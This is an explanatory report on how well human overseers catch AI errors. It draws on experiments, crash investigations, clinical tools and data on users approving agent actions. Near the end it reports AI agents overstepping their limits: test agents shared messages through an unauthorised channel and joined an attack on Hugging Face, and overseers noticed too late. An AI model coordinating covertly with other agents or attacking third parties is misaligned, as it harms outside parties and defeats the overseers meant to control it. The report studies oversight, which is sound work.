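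An overseer who judged every item on ChatGPT's list correctly would have missed more than half of the planted faults. A test of oversight should therefore include both faults the AI system missed and wrong statements for the overseer to reject. Researchers still know little about how this work affects reviewers over time, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue in people who review AI-written code.

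### People with AI against the better of the two

An overseer who catches some errors may still not improve the result. In the example with 50 wrong outputs, suppose each output is a yes-or-no decision that the overseer can reverse. The overseer corrects 30 errors but creates 95 new ones, so the total rises from 50 to 115. Reviewing the outputs is then worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a wrongful reversal. With 5 wrong outputs per 1,000, a missed error would have to do about 33 times as much harm.

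In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed effect sizes as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
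|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment in which the result differed by task. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. When it was classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

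This is awkward for human oversight, because people lowered the accuracy in cases where the AI system outperformed them, and those are the cases in which organisations have most reason to use one. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for physicians with a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

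The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against oversight than it looks. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most of the measures were general, such as accuracy, which can give a harmless mistake the same weight as a fatal one. An overseer who lowers accuracy by four points could still prevent the worst outcomes. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results provide little evidence about supervisors who intervene only occasionally. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that people alone can be the right comparison where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

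A provider who claims that human oversight makes a system safer should compare the overseen system with the same system running alone. Comparing it with an unaided person can make oversight look more effective than it is, since the AI may be responsible for all of the improvement.

### Training, delay and second reviewers

Twenty hours of training was not enough to stop planted errors from lowering physicians' scores in Qazi and colleagues' trial. All the physicians had completed the training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites work suggesting that AI brings larger benefits when physicians also receive training, but that could be because they make better use of good advice, with no change in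 how often they catch bad advice. To test whether training helps physicians catch errors, researchers would have to assign it at random and then plant errors.

A forced delay makes the overseer wait before accepting an output. It should help if people miss errors because they rush, but Tufano and colleagues' results are a reason for doubt. Developers with the AI's list spent about as long on their reviews as those without it, and still concentrated on the lines it mentioned. A delay of thirty seconds on each of 1,000 outputs also adds more than eight hours of work, and an overseer who has to stop a wrong dose can't wait.

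Showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own, as Tufano and colleagues suggest, may be more promising. This could matter because, as Baum and Laux explain, an overseer's value as an independent check often depends on whether they form their judgement separately from the system or through it. But the person then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the reason for using AI. Forming a separate judgement is also impossible in some settings. Baum and Laux give the example of a surgeon who sees internal structures through an augmented-reality display and so has no separate view to start from.

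A second reviewer can improve both sensitivity and the catch rate. If two overseers each catch 60% of wrong outputs independently, and either can reject an output, together they catch 84%. Their false override rate also rises, from 10% to 19%, but sensitivity still increases from about 1.5 to 1.9. The AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match works this way, since one refusal blocks the match.

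A second reviewer adds less if both people find the same errors difficult. Suppose half of the wrong outputs are obvious and everyone catches them, while each reviewer catches only 20% of the rest. Each catches 60% overall, but the pair catches 68%, rather than the 84% expected if their misses were independent. Two designated overseers may also each leave the job to the other, a risk Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to hiring. A tester should therefore measure the pair's catch rate directly instead of calculating it from their individual rates.

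The second reviewer can also be a machine. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy score based on ratings from three language models from different families. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

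This is the best evidence here that a remedy works, but the interval is wide and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The task may also have been easier for the three models because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In real use, models trained on similar data could share an error, and the traffic light would then be green.

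### What frameworks for effective oversight require

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways in which oversight can be effective, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, people and AI together do better than either alone. A provider could test a handover by timing it, error detection by planting errors, and synergy by making the kind of comparison that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. If a requirement for "effective oversight" doesn't specify which of these it means, the provider can choose the easiest.

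The framework also lists three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervening. A tester could measure most of them:

| Precondition | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| The overseer has the necessary information | Share of planted errors for which a usable cue appears before the deadline |
| The overseer notices it | Share of those cues that the overseer reports seeing |
| The overseer interprets it correctly | Share of noticed cues that lead to the right judgement, and the false override rate |
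| The overseer is able to act | Checks of access rights and skills in a drill; willingness is harder to test |
| A suitable intervention is available | Time to intervene, and share of attempts that work |

Measuring each step separately shows where errors get through. Suppose a usable cue appears for 70% of wrong outputs, and the overseer notices 90% of those cues and correctly interprets 95% of the ones noticed. The overseer then catches about 60% of wrong outputs. Noticing and correctly interpreting every cue would raise this to 70%, and going higher would require a better display.

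Overseers' willingness to reject AI outputs is difficult to test because it depends on the workplace. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A volunteer in an experiment has no such target and loses nothing by rejecting an output. Planting errors during normal work would test overseers under this pressure, provided they didn't know which cases were tests.

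A catch rate for single outputs also misses problems that appear only in aggregate. A recruiter could find every rejection plausible even though the system turns down far too many older applicants. Gaube and colleagues assign such patterns to a separate layer of oversight, in which developers and others examine results over days or weeks. Testers could plant such a pattern in past records and check whether reviewers find it and how many wrong decisions accumulate first.

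Gaube and colleagues define effectiveness as a reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. The experiments counted wrong ratings, diagnoses and judgements about code, which measure harm only indirectly. Testers could measure it better by giving more weight to the errors that would hurt people most, but they would need to agree on the weights. Tufano and colleagues had two experienced developers rate the severity of code problems from 1 to 3. One rarely gave a 1 where the other gave a 3, but their agreement was only 0.315 on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

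## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide

A common argument for requiring explanations is that an overseer who can see the reasons for an output may find its errors more easily. Researchers test this by showing an explanation to some people and not to others, then comparing how well the two groups do.

### Predicting, deciding and doing the real job

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sorted tests of explanations by how close they come to real use. In the closest, real users do their real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. This is expensive, but it directly measures whether people find more errors. A cheaper test gives ordinary volunteers a simplified task. The cheapest tests, which include computed scores for faithfulness, involve no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once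 experiments on people have validated the kind of model in question.

Researchers can give volunteers a prediction test or a decision test. In a prediction test, they use an explanation to work out what the model will output, or what would have to change for it to output something else. In a decision test, they see the output and decide whether to follow it. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs to predict the model, while an overseer needs to recognise when it is wrong.

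Simple models are easier for people to predict. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out a model's output, either from scratch or after a small change to the input. Accuracy fell as the number of calculation steps rose. In *Editable XAI* (2026), people who could edit an explanation understood the model better than those who could only read it. Earlier studies found that explanations describing what would have to change to get a different output also helped, but a house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) did not confirm this.

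### Appropriate reliance

People rely on a system appropriately if they accept its right outputs and correct its wrong ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use this definition and measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that people accept. Overreliance is therefore 100% minus the catch rate. Underreliance means failing to accept right outputs, and the false override rate measures it.

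People's accuracy alone doesn't show whether they rely on an AI system appropriately. In an invented example, a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right 85% of the time. People accept 70% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, and reverse the rest, so their final answers are right 64% of the time. With explanations, they accept 80% of both, and their accuracy rises to 71%, although they are no better at recognising errors.

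Many early results in favour of explanations may have come about because explanations made people agree more often with an AI that was more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations improved people's performance, and in all eight the AI would have done better alone. In one of them, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their score.

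### A visible formula and a flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats. In the first, most participants had help from a model that used either two or eight features of each flat. Some could see the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only the predicted price. These participants all saw the same predictions for almost all the flats, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

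People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations according to the test statistics. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than other participants did, even though following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate.

The last flat was fictitious and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price for it was much too high, and people who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in a repeat with 750 people. For a less unusual flat, with two bathrooms, neither experiment found a clear difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

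A later experiment suggests that information overload was the cause, because the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared when the display warned people that a flat was unusual. People who saw a formula also corrected it better in an experiment where they made their own estimate first, which supports showing an AI system's output only after the overseer has formed a view. However, the participants were online workers paid a flat fee, and a professional valuer might notice an oddity such as three bathrooms without a warning.

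### When the AI is only as good as the person

In their own experiment, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, so that people could not do well just by agreeing with it. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Those who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted text or a short argument.

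On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. None of the explanations, including those written by an expert, significantly improved accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence.

The averages combine opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already spot the AI's mistakes about books and so learned to rely on it less. The same kind of explanation can therefore help or hinder people in catching the AI's errors, depending on the task.

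*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed part of this experiment and another on detecting deceptive text. In the deceptive text experiment, all three types of explanation reliably improved decisions. The tasks differed in how much explanations could improve on the decisions people made without them. The paper recommends first having people do a task without explanations, so that designers can choose explanations that supply what people lack.

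### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. They tested this in five studies with 731 people and a simulated AI that picked one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the chosen exit, and when the exit was wrong, the path ran through a wall.

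In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance. In mazes of 50 by 50, where finding the exit unaided was slow, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but did not help, presumably because they were tedious to follow. In another version, seen by only 15 people, the path turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Paying a bonus of 50 cents per correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced overreliance.

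These studies are good evidence that explanations can improve oversight, but they used an unusually helpful kind of explanation. Anyone can follow a path through a maze to confirm the AI's answer without knowing how the AI found it, whereas a list of the factors that raised an applicant's credit score doesn't prove that the score is right. A program that reviews contracts and quotes the clause it relies on would be closer to the maze example, because a lawyer can read the clause.

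### Explanations written by language models

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They varied whether a language model's answers to difficult factual questions came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources increased reliance on correct answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on incorrect ones. This fits the maze results, since a source gives people something to check.

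People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This evidence is weaker because only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve, along with answers from the model DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged four correct and four incorrect answers. The last column of the table shows the sensitivity calculated from the results, using the formula from signal detection theory.

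| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | Correct answers rejected (false override rate) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.2 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.4 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.5 |
| Model's full reasoning | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.6 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The sensitivities don't support this, because people did at least as well with the full reasoning. Its advantage came from people rejecting fewer correct answers, but they caught the largest share of wrong answers when shown the arguments for and against. A hospital worried about missed errors might therefore prefer those arguments.

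The ranking could also be due to chance, since only 25 people saw each version. Two-sided arguments raised the catch rate by about 7 percentage points over showing the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to 21.

Participants were poor judges of what helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more often than any other explanation, although it had the lowest catch rate. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and only 55.8% of their judgements were right, compared with 66.7% when they found it unhelpful.

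In other experiments too, better performance did not come with higher satisfaction. *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) found that explanations of what would have to change for a different outcome improved people's performance but scored poorly on satisfaction and simplicity. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), charts about the AI's fairness led people to make fairer parole decisions, but the tool's average usability score fell from 72.8 to 65.2. A standard that judged explanations by user surveys could therefore reject explanations that improve decisions.

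### Whether faithful explanations help more

If explanations with high faithfulness scores reliably helped people more, a standard could use the computed score instead of tests with people. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who completed 3,735 case reviews. Some reviews took place in a sandboxed copy of a working fraud-detection system, so the study comes close to testing real users on their real task.

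Each case came with a risk score and, except in a control condition, an explanation based on one of eight versions of the method behind SHAP. The explanations shared a layout and differed only in their numbers and the reasons derived from them. None of the eight versions made participants more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. Scores computed for the explanations, including one from a deletion test, poorly predicted how clear people found an explanation or how confident they felt.

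If the reviews were spread evenly, each version had only about 415, so the study could have missed an improvement in accuracy of a few percentage points. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is still bad for oversight, because a more confident analyst may be less inclined to look again.

Earlier work with images found a similar mismatch. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested explanations in three tasks, including spotting that a model told huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), faithfulness scores poorly predicted how useful an explanation was, and in two of the tasks the more faithful explanations tended to be less useful. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, no explanation method helped people beyond the baseline.

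Other studies compared computed scores with people's ratings. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) found a rather weak correlation for image explanations, and *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that combining several scores did not make them reliable substitutes for human evaluation. Because ratings can be misleading, these findings are weaker evidence against the scores than the results on performance are.

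A faithful explanation may not help an overseer decide, because it describes why the model gave an output and not whether the output is right. If a tumour-detection program flags a scan because of a dense patch of tissue, an accurate heat map will highlight that patch whether or not it is a tumour. A faithful explanation helps most when the model's reason is visibly bad, for example when it flagged the scan because of a mark left by the scanner.

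*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes calling an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. This test would suit the loan applicant. But passing it wouldn't show that an explanation helps an overseer catch more errors, since the people who were best at predicting the flat-price model were no better at correcting it.

### What a pass mark would have to name

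A standard can't set a single pass mark for "understandable explanations", because the results depend on the user, the task and the decision. Highlighting the path helped people in large mazes but not in small ones. Showing people the model's formula helped them predict its output but not correct its mistakes. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 56.7% with two-sided arguments. People who already knew the solution judged it correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 61.5% with two-sided arguments, though these last two figures come from few cases.

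A hypothetical requirement that names all three might cover radiologists in their first five years who decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram. If the AI's suggestion is wrong in one of every 20 cases, they would have to catch at least 70% of the wrong suggestions and override at most 10% of the correct ones. They would also have to catch a higher share of the wrong suggestions than a similar group that sees the suggestions without explanations. Without this comparison, the provider could pass because the radiologists are skilled, even if the explanations are useless.

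Testing every combination of user, task and decision would be expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest looking for features that make tasks alike, such as how much time people have and how expert they are. If the effects of an explanation depended mainly on a few such features, a result from one hospital task might carry over to another.

Testing explanations also has an advantage over telling developers to write good ones. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) describes an experiment in which students on a graduate software course struggled to design meaningful explanations for users, although 63% of them had experience as data scientists.

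### Usability testing of medical devices

Medical device makers already have to test how people use their products. The international standard, IEC 62366-1, requires them to describe the intended users, patients and surroundings, identify foreseeable mistakes and the situations in which they could cause harm, and improve the design through early trials. Representative users then carry out safety-related tasks with the finished interface. For an infusion pump, evaluators might watch nurses set a dose and respond to an alarm, then ask those who made a mistake what misled them.

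A standard for explanations could require the provider to name the users and the decision they have to make, list the wrong outputs that would do the most harm, and test the explanation on people who resemble those users.

However, IEC 62366-1 sets no maximum error rate. The manufacturer analyses the mistakes and decides through risk management whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The tests are also small. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If all 15 complete a task without error, the true error rate could still be as high as 18% at 95% confidence.

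A usability test with fifteen people is often enough to find a confusing button, because many of them will make the same mistake and can say why. The effect of an explanation is harder to detect, because someone who accepts a wrong diagnosis has used the interface correctly and may not know that the explanation influenced them. Testers therefore need a comparison group and a much larger sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong outputs that people catch, each group would have to judge nearly 400 wrong outputs, or more if each person judges several.

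An AI system also produces a new explanation for every case, whereas a pump's buttons stay the same. The tester therefore has to sample explanations as well as people. An update to the model could change the explanations enough to require a new test.

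## What happened when people oversaw AI systems in use

A person overseeing an AI system at work may have to stay alert for months while the system is nearly always right. Short experiments cannot reproduce this, but accident investigations and studies of systems in use show how well people stay alert.

### The safety operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video from inside the car to establish where the operator had been looking (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

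The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes before the crash. The operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where her phone was streaming a video. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The final glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

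The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never predicted her path correctly. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before acting, to allow for false alarms and to let the operator take over, so the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond.

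Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other. It relied on a person to brake instead. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

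The operator's employment record gave Uber no reason for concern. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance. Supervisors could watch video from inside the car but rarely did. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when it seldom fails.

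A distraction warning might not have saved the pedestrian. Under the EU limit of 3.5 seconds of looking away, it would have sounded about 2.5 seconds before impact. NTSB's figures imply that the car could have stopped in time only if full braking began at least 2.1 seconds before impact, which would have left the operator about 0.4 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake hard. Warnings earlier in the trip, or a supervisor who saw a record of them, might have helped more. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

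### Drivers who passed the attention check

The US road safety agency NHTSA investigated ordinary drivers' use of Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to supervise. According to its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), investigators reviewed 956 reported crashes. They excluded 489 for reasons such as another driver being at fault or too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal.

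NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, and for at least 10 seconds in 19. In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

Tesla's Autopilot measured driver engagement largely by slight force on the steering wheel and set a threshold for passing. Some drivers who met it still hit things that had been in view for ten seconds, so force on the wheel was too weak a sign that the driver was watching the road.

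A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, but it can also miss distraction. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in 2024 in which Fords hit stationary cars at over 70 mph, killing three people in total. Ford's system reset its distraction timer whenever the driver glanced at the road, so a driver could look away repeatedly without getting a warning. It also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the line of sight to the road. In both crashes, the driver ahead had swerved around the stationary car moments earlier, although one then lost control and hit a barrier.

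Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's warnings. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of them had received the remedy by the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention. In April 2024, after further crashes and its own preliminary tests of updated cars, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). One part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it.

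Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that a member of Congress has since cited 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos suggest that the problem persists, but they do not show how common it is.

### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

Overseers did better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the report for "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

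A fault made the tool read some of the records as zero, so screeners saw wrong scores. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors into real work on purpose. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores on the screen with recalculated ones.

When the tool showed a mandatory flag, screeners chose not to investigate 34% of the time overall and 43% of the time when the flag was wrong. This difference corresponds to a sensitivity of at least about 0.2, and by that measure they could barely tell wrong flags from correct ones.

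Screeners did much better when the score they saw was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the first group but only 15% of the second. This suggests that the screeners had good reasons for treating the two groups differently.

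This pattern doesn't prove that screeners noticed the errors. Someone who ignored the tool and judged each report from the call and the records would also have investigated more of the cases the tool had scored too low. The screeners did pay some attention to the tool, since the share of the highest-risk reports they investigated rose from 58% to 71% after it was introduced. But independent judgement may explain the result as much as error detection does. In addition, the study counts a flag as wrong when it differs from the recalculated score, and screeners may have had good reasons to disagree with that score too.

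Their working conditions help explain why they did better than the operator in Tempe. They had to decide every case themselves, which makes them approvers in Baum and Laux's terms, while the operator only had to intervene when something went wrong. They could also look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well.

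### Robustness failures that overseers inherit

When an overseer relies on a system's warnings, the oversight is only as good as those warnings. Epic, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, built a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Hundreds of hospitals were using it when the paper was published.

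At the alert threshold studied, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. When comparing a patient who had sepsis with one who did not, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher risk score 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83% on this measure.

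Epic objected that the study left out the tuning each hospital is supposed to do before using the model. But if every hospital has to tune the model, its performance at one is a poor guide to its performance at the next, and someone has to test it again at each one. In 2022 Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), counted only the predictions that the original model made before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. Its performance fell to about chance level. The model seems to have picked up signs of the doctors' own suspicion, such as the tests they ordered, so it could score well on past records and still add little to what the doctors knew.

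Changing conditions can also overload the people who receive the alerts, giving them more to check when they have the least time. In a separate study of 24 US hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, depends on the road in the same way. Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which the system did not alert drivers quickly enough in fog and other poor conditions. The cameras had failed to detect hazards, which also delayed the warning to drivers. Tesla has told the regulator that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes. A benchmark with foggy images could measure the loss of accuracy, but not whether the car warns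 the driver in time.

### Whether a nominal overseer shifts the blame

Such cases support a broader criticism of laws that rely on human oversight. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and found two flaws. First, the policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's errors and biases, but most research suggests they cannot do so reliably. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security, which makes agencies more willing to adopt flawed algorithms and makes vendors and officials less accountable for the resulting harm.

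Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, extend the charge to companies that advertise a "human in the loop" without saying what that person does or whether it helps. They compare this to greenwashing and see a legal incentive for it, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could avoid having to honour those rights by having an employee click "confirm". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

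The aftermath of the Tempe crash shows how the overseer can end up being blamed. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and ineffective supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

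The child-welfare study is the best evidence against this criticism. Screeners' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the wrong ones, while full automation would have passed every error on to families. Even an overseer who catches fewer than half of the errors reduces harm overall, provided that wrongful overrides don't cause more harm than the overseer prevents.

The first flaw Green identifies therefore doesn't apply to all overseers, although it does apply to people who watch a reliable machine and wait for it to fail. The second is harder to answer, because a policy that only requires someone to be present treats the screener and the operator alike. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they show evidence that their form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review. Most organisations couldn't do this today because they don't keep the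 necessary records.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

AI agents often ask the user for permission before they run a command or change a file, which nominally makes the user an approver. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests.

That figure shows that the prompts rarely change what happens. People tend to stop reading prompts of that kind, but the figure doesn't show how many requests users approved without reading them. If 99% of an agent's requests were harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%.

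How often users turn off the approval prompts is a better measure of unreviewed approval. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%.

The experienced users still supervised the agent, however. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may be a sensible use of attention, or it may put them in the same position as the operator in Tempe. We can't tell which from interruption counts, because nobody knows how many interruptions were needed.

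Approving an agent's actions one by one also works only if the agent asks for approval and a person can keep up with the requests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person reading day and night would have needed more than 24 days to read them all.

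The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Human review at that speed can explain an incident and help prevent the next one, but it can't stop an attack that lasts three days. To stop it, overseers would have needed automatic monitoring that raised an alarm or halted the agents.

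### Records that would give a catch rate

Studying field cases is a good way to find failures that tests missed. Uber's software had no category for a pedestrian crossing the road outside a crosswalk, and Ford's timer counted a glance as attention. An investigator could find each of these faults from a single crash.

Crash files are a poor measure of how often oversight works. A driver who brakes in time has no crash to report, so the files contain the errors that drivers missed and almost none that they caught. The 211 frontal crashes in the Tesla inquiry are consistent with drivers having caught 211 other Autopilot errors (a catch rate of 50%) or 200,000 (99.9%).

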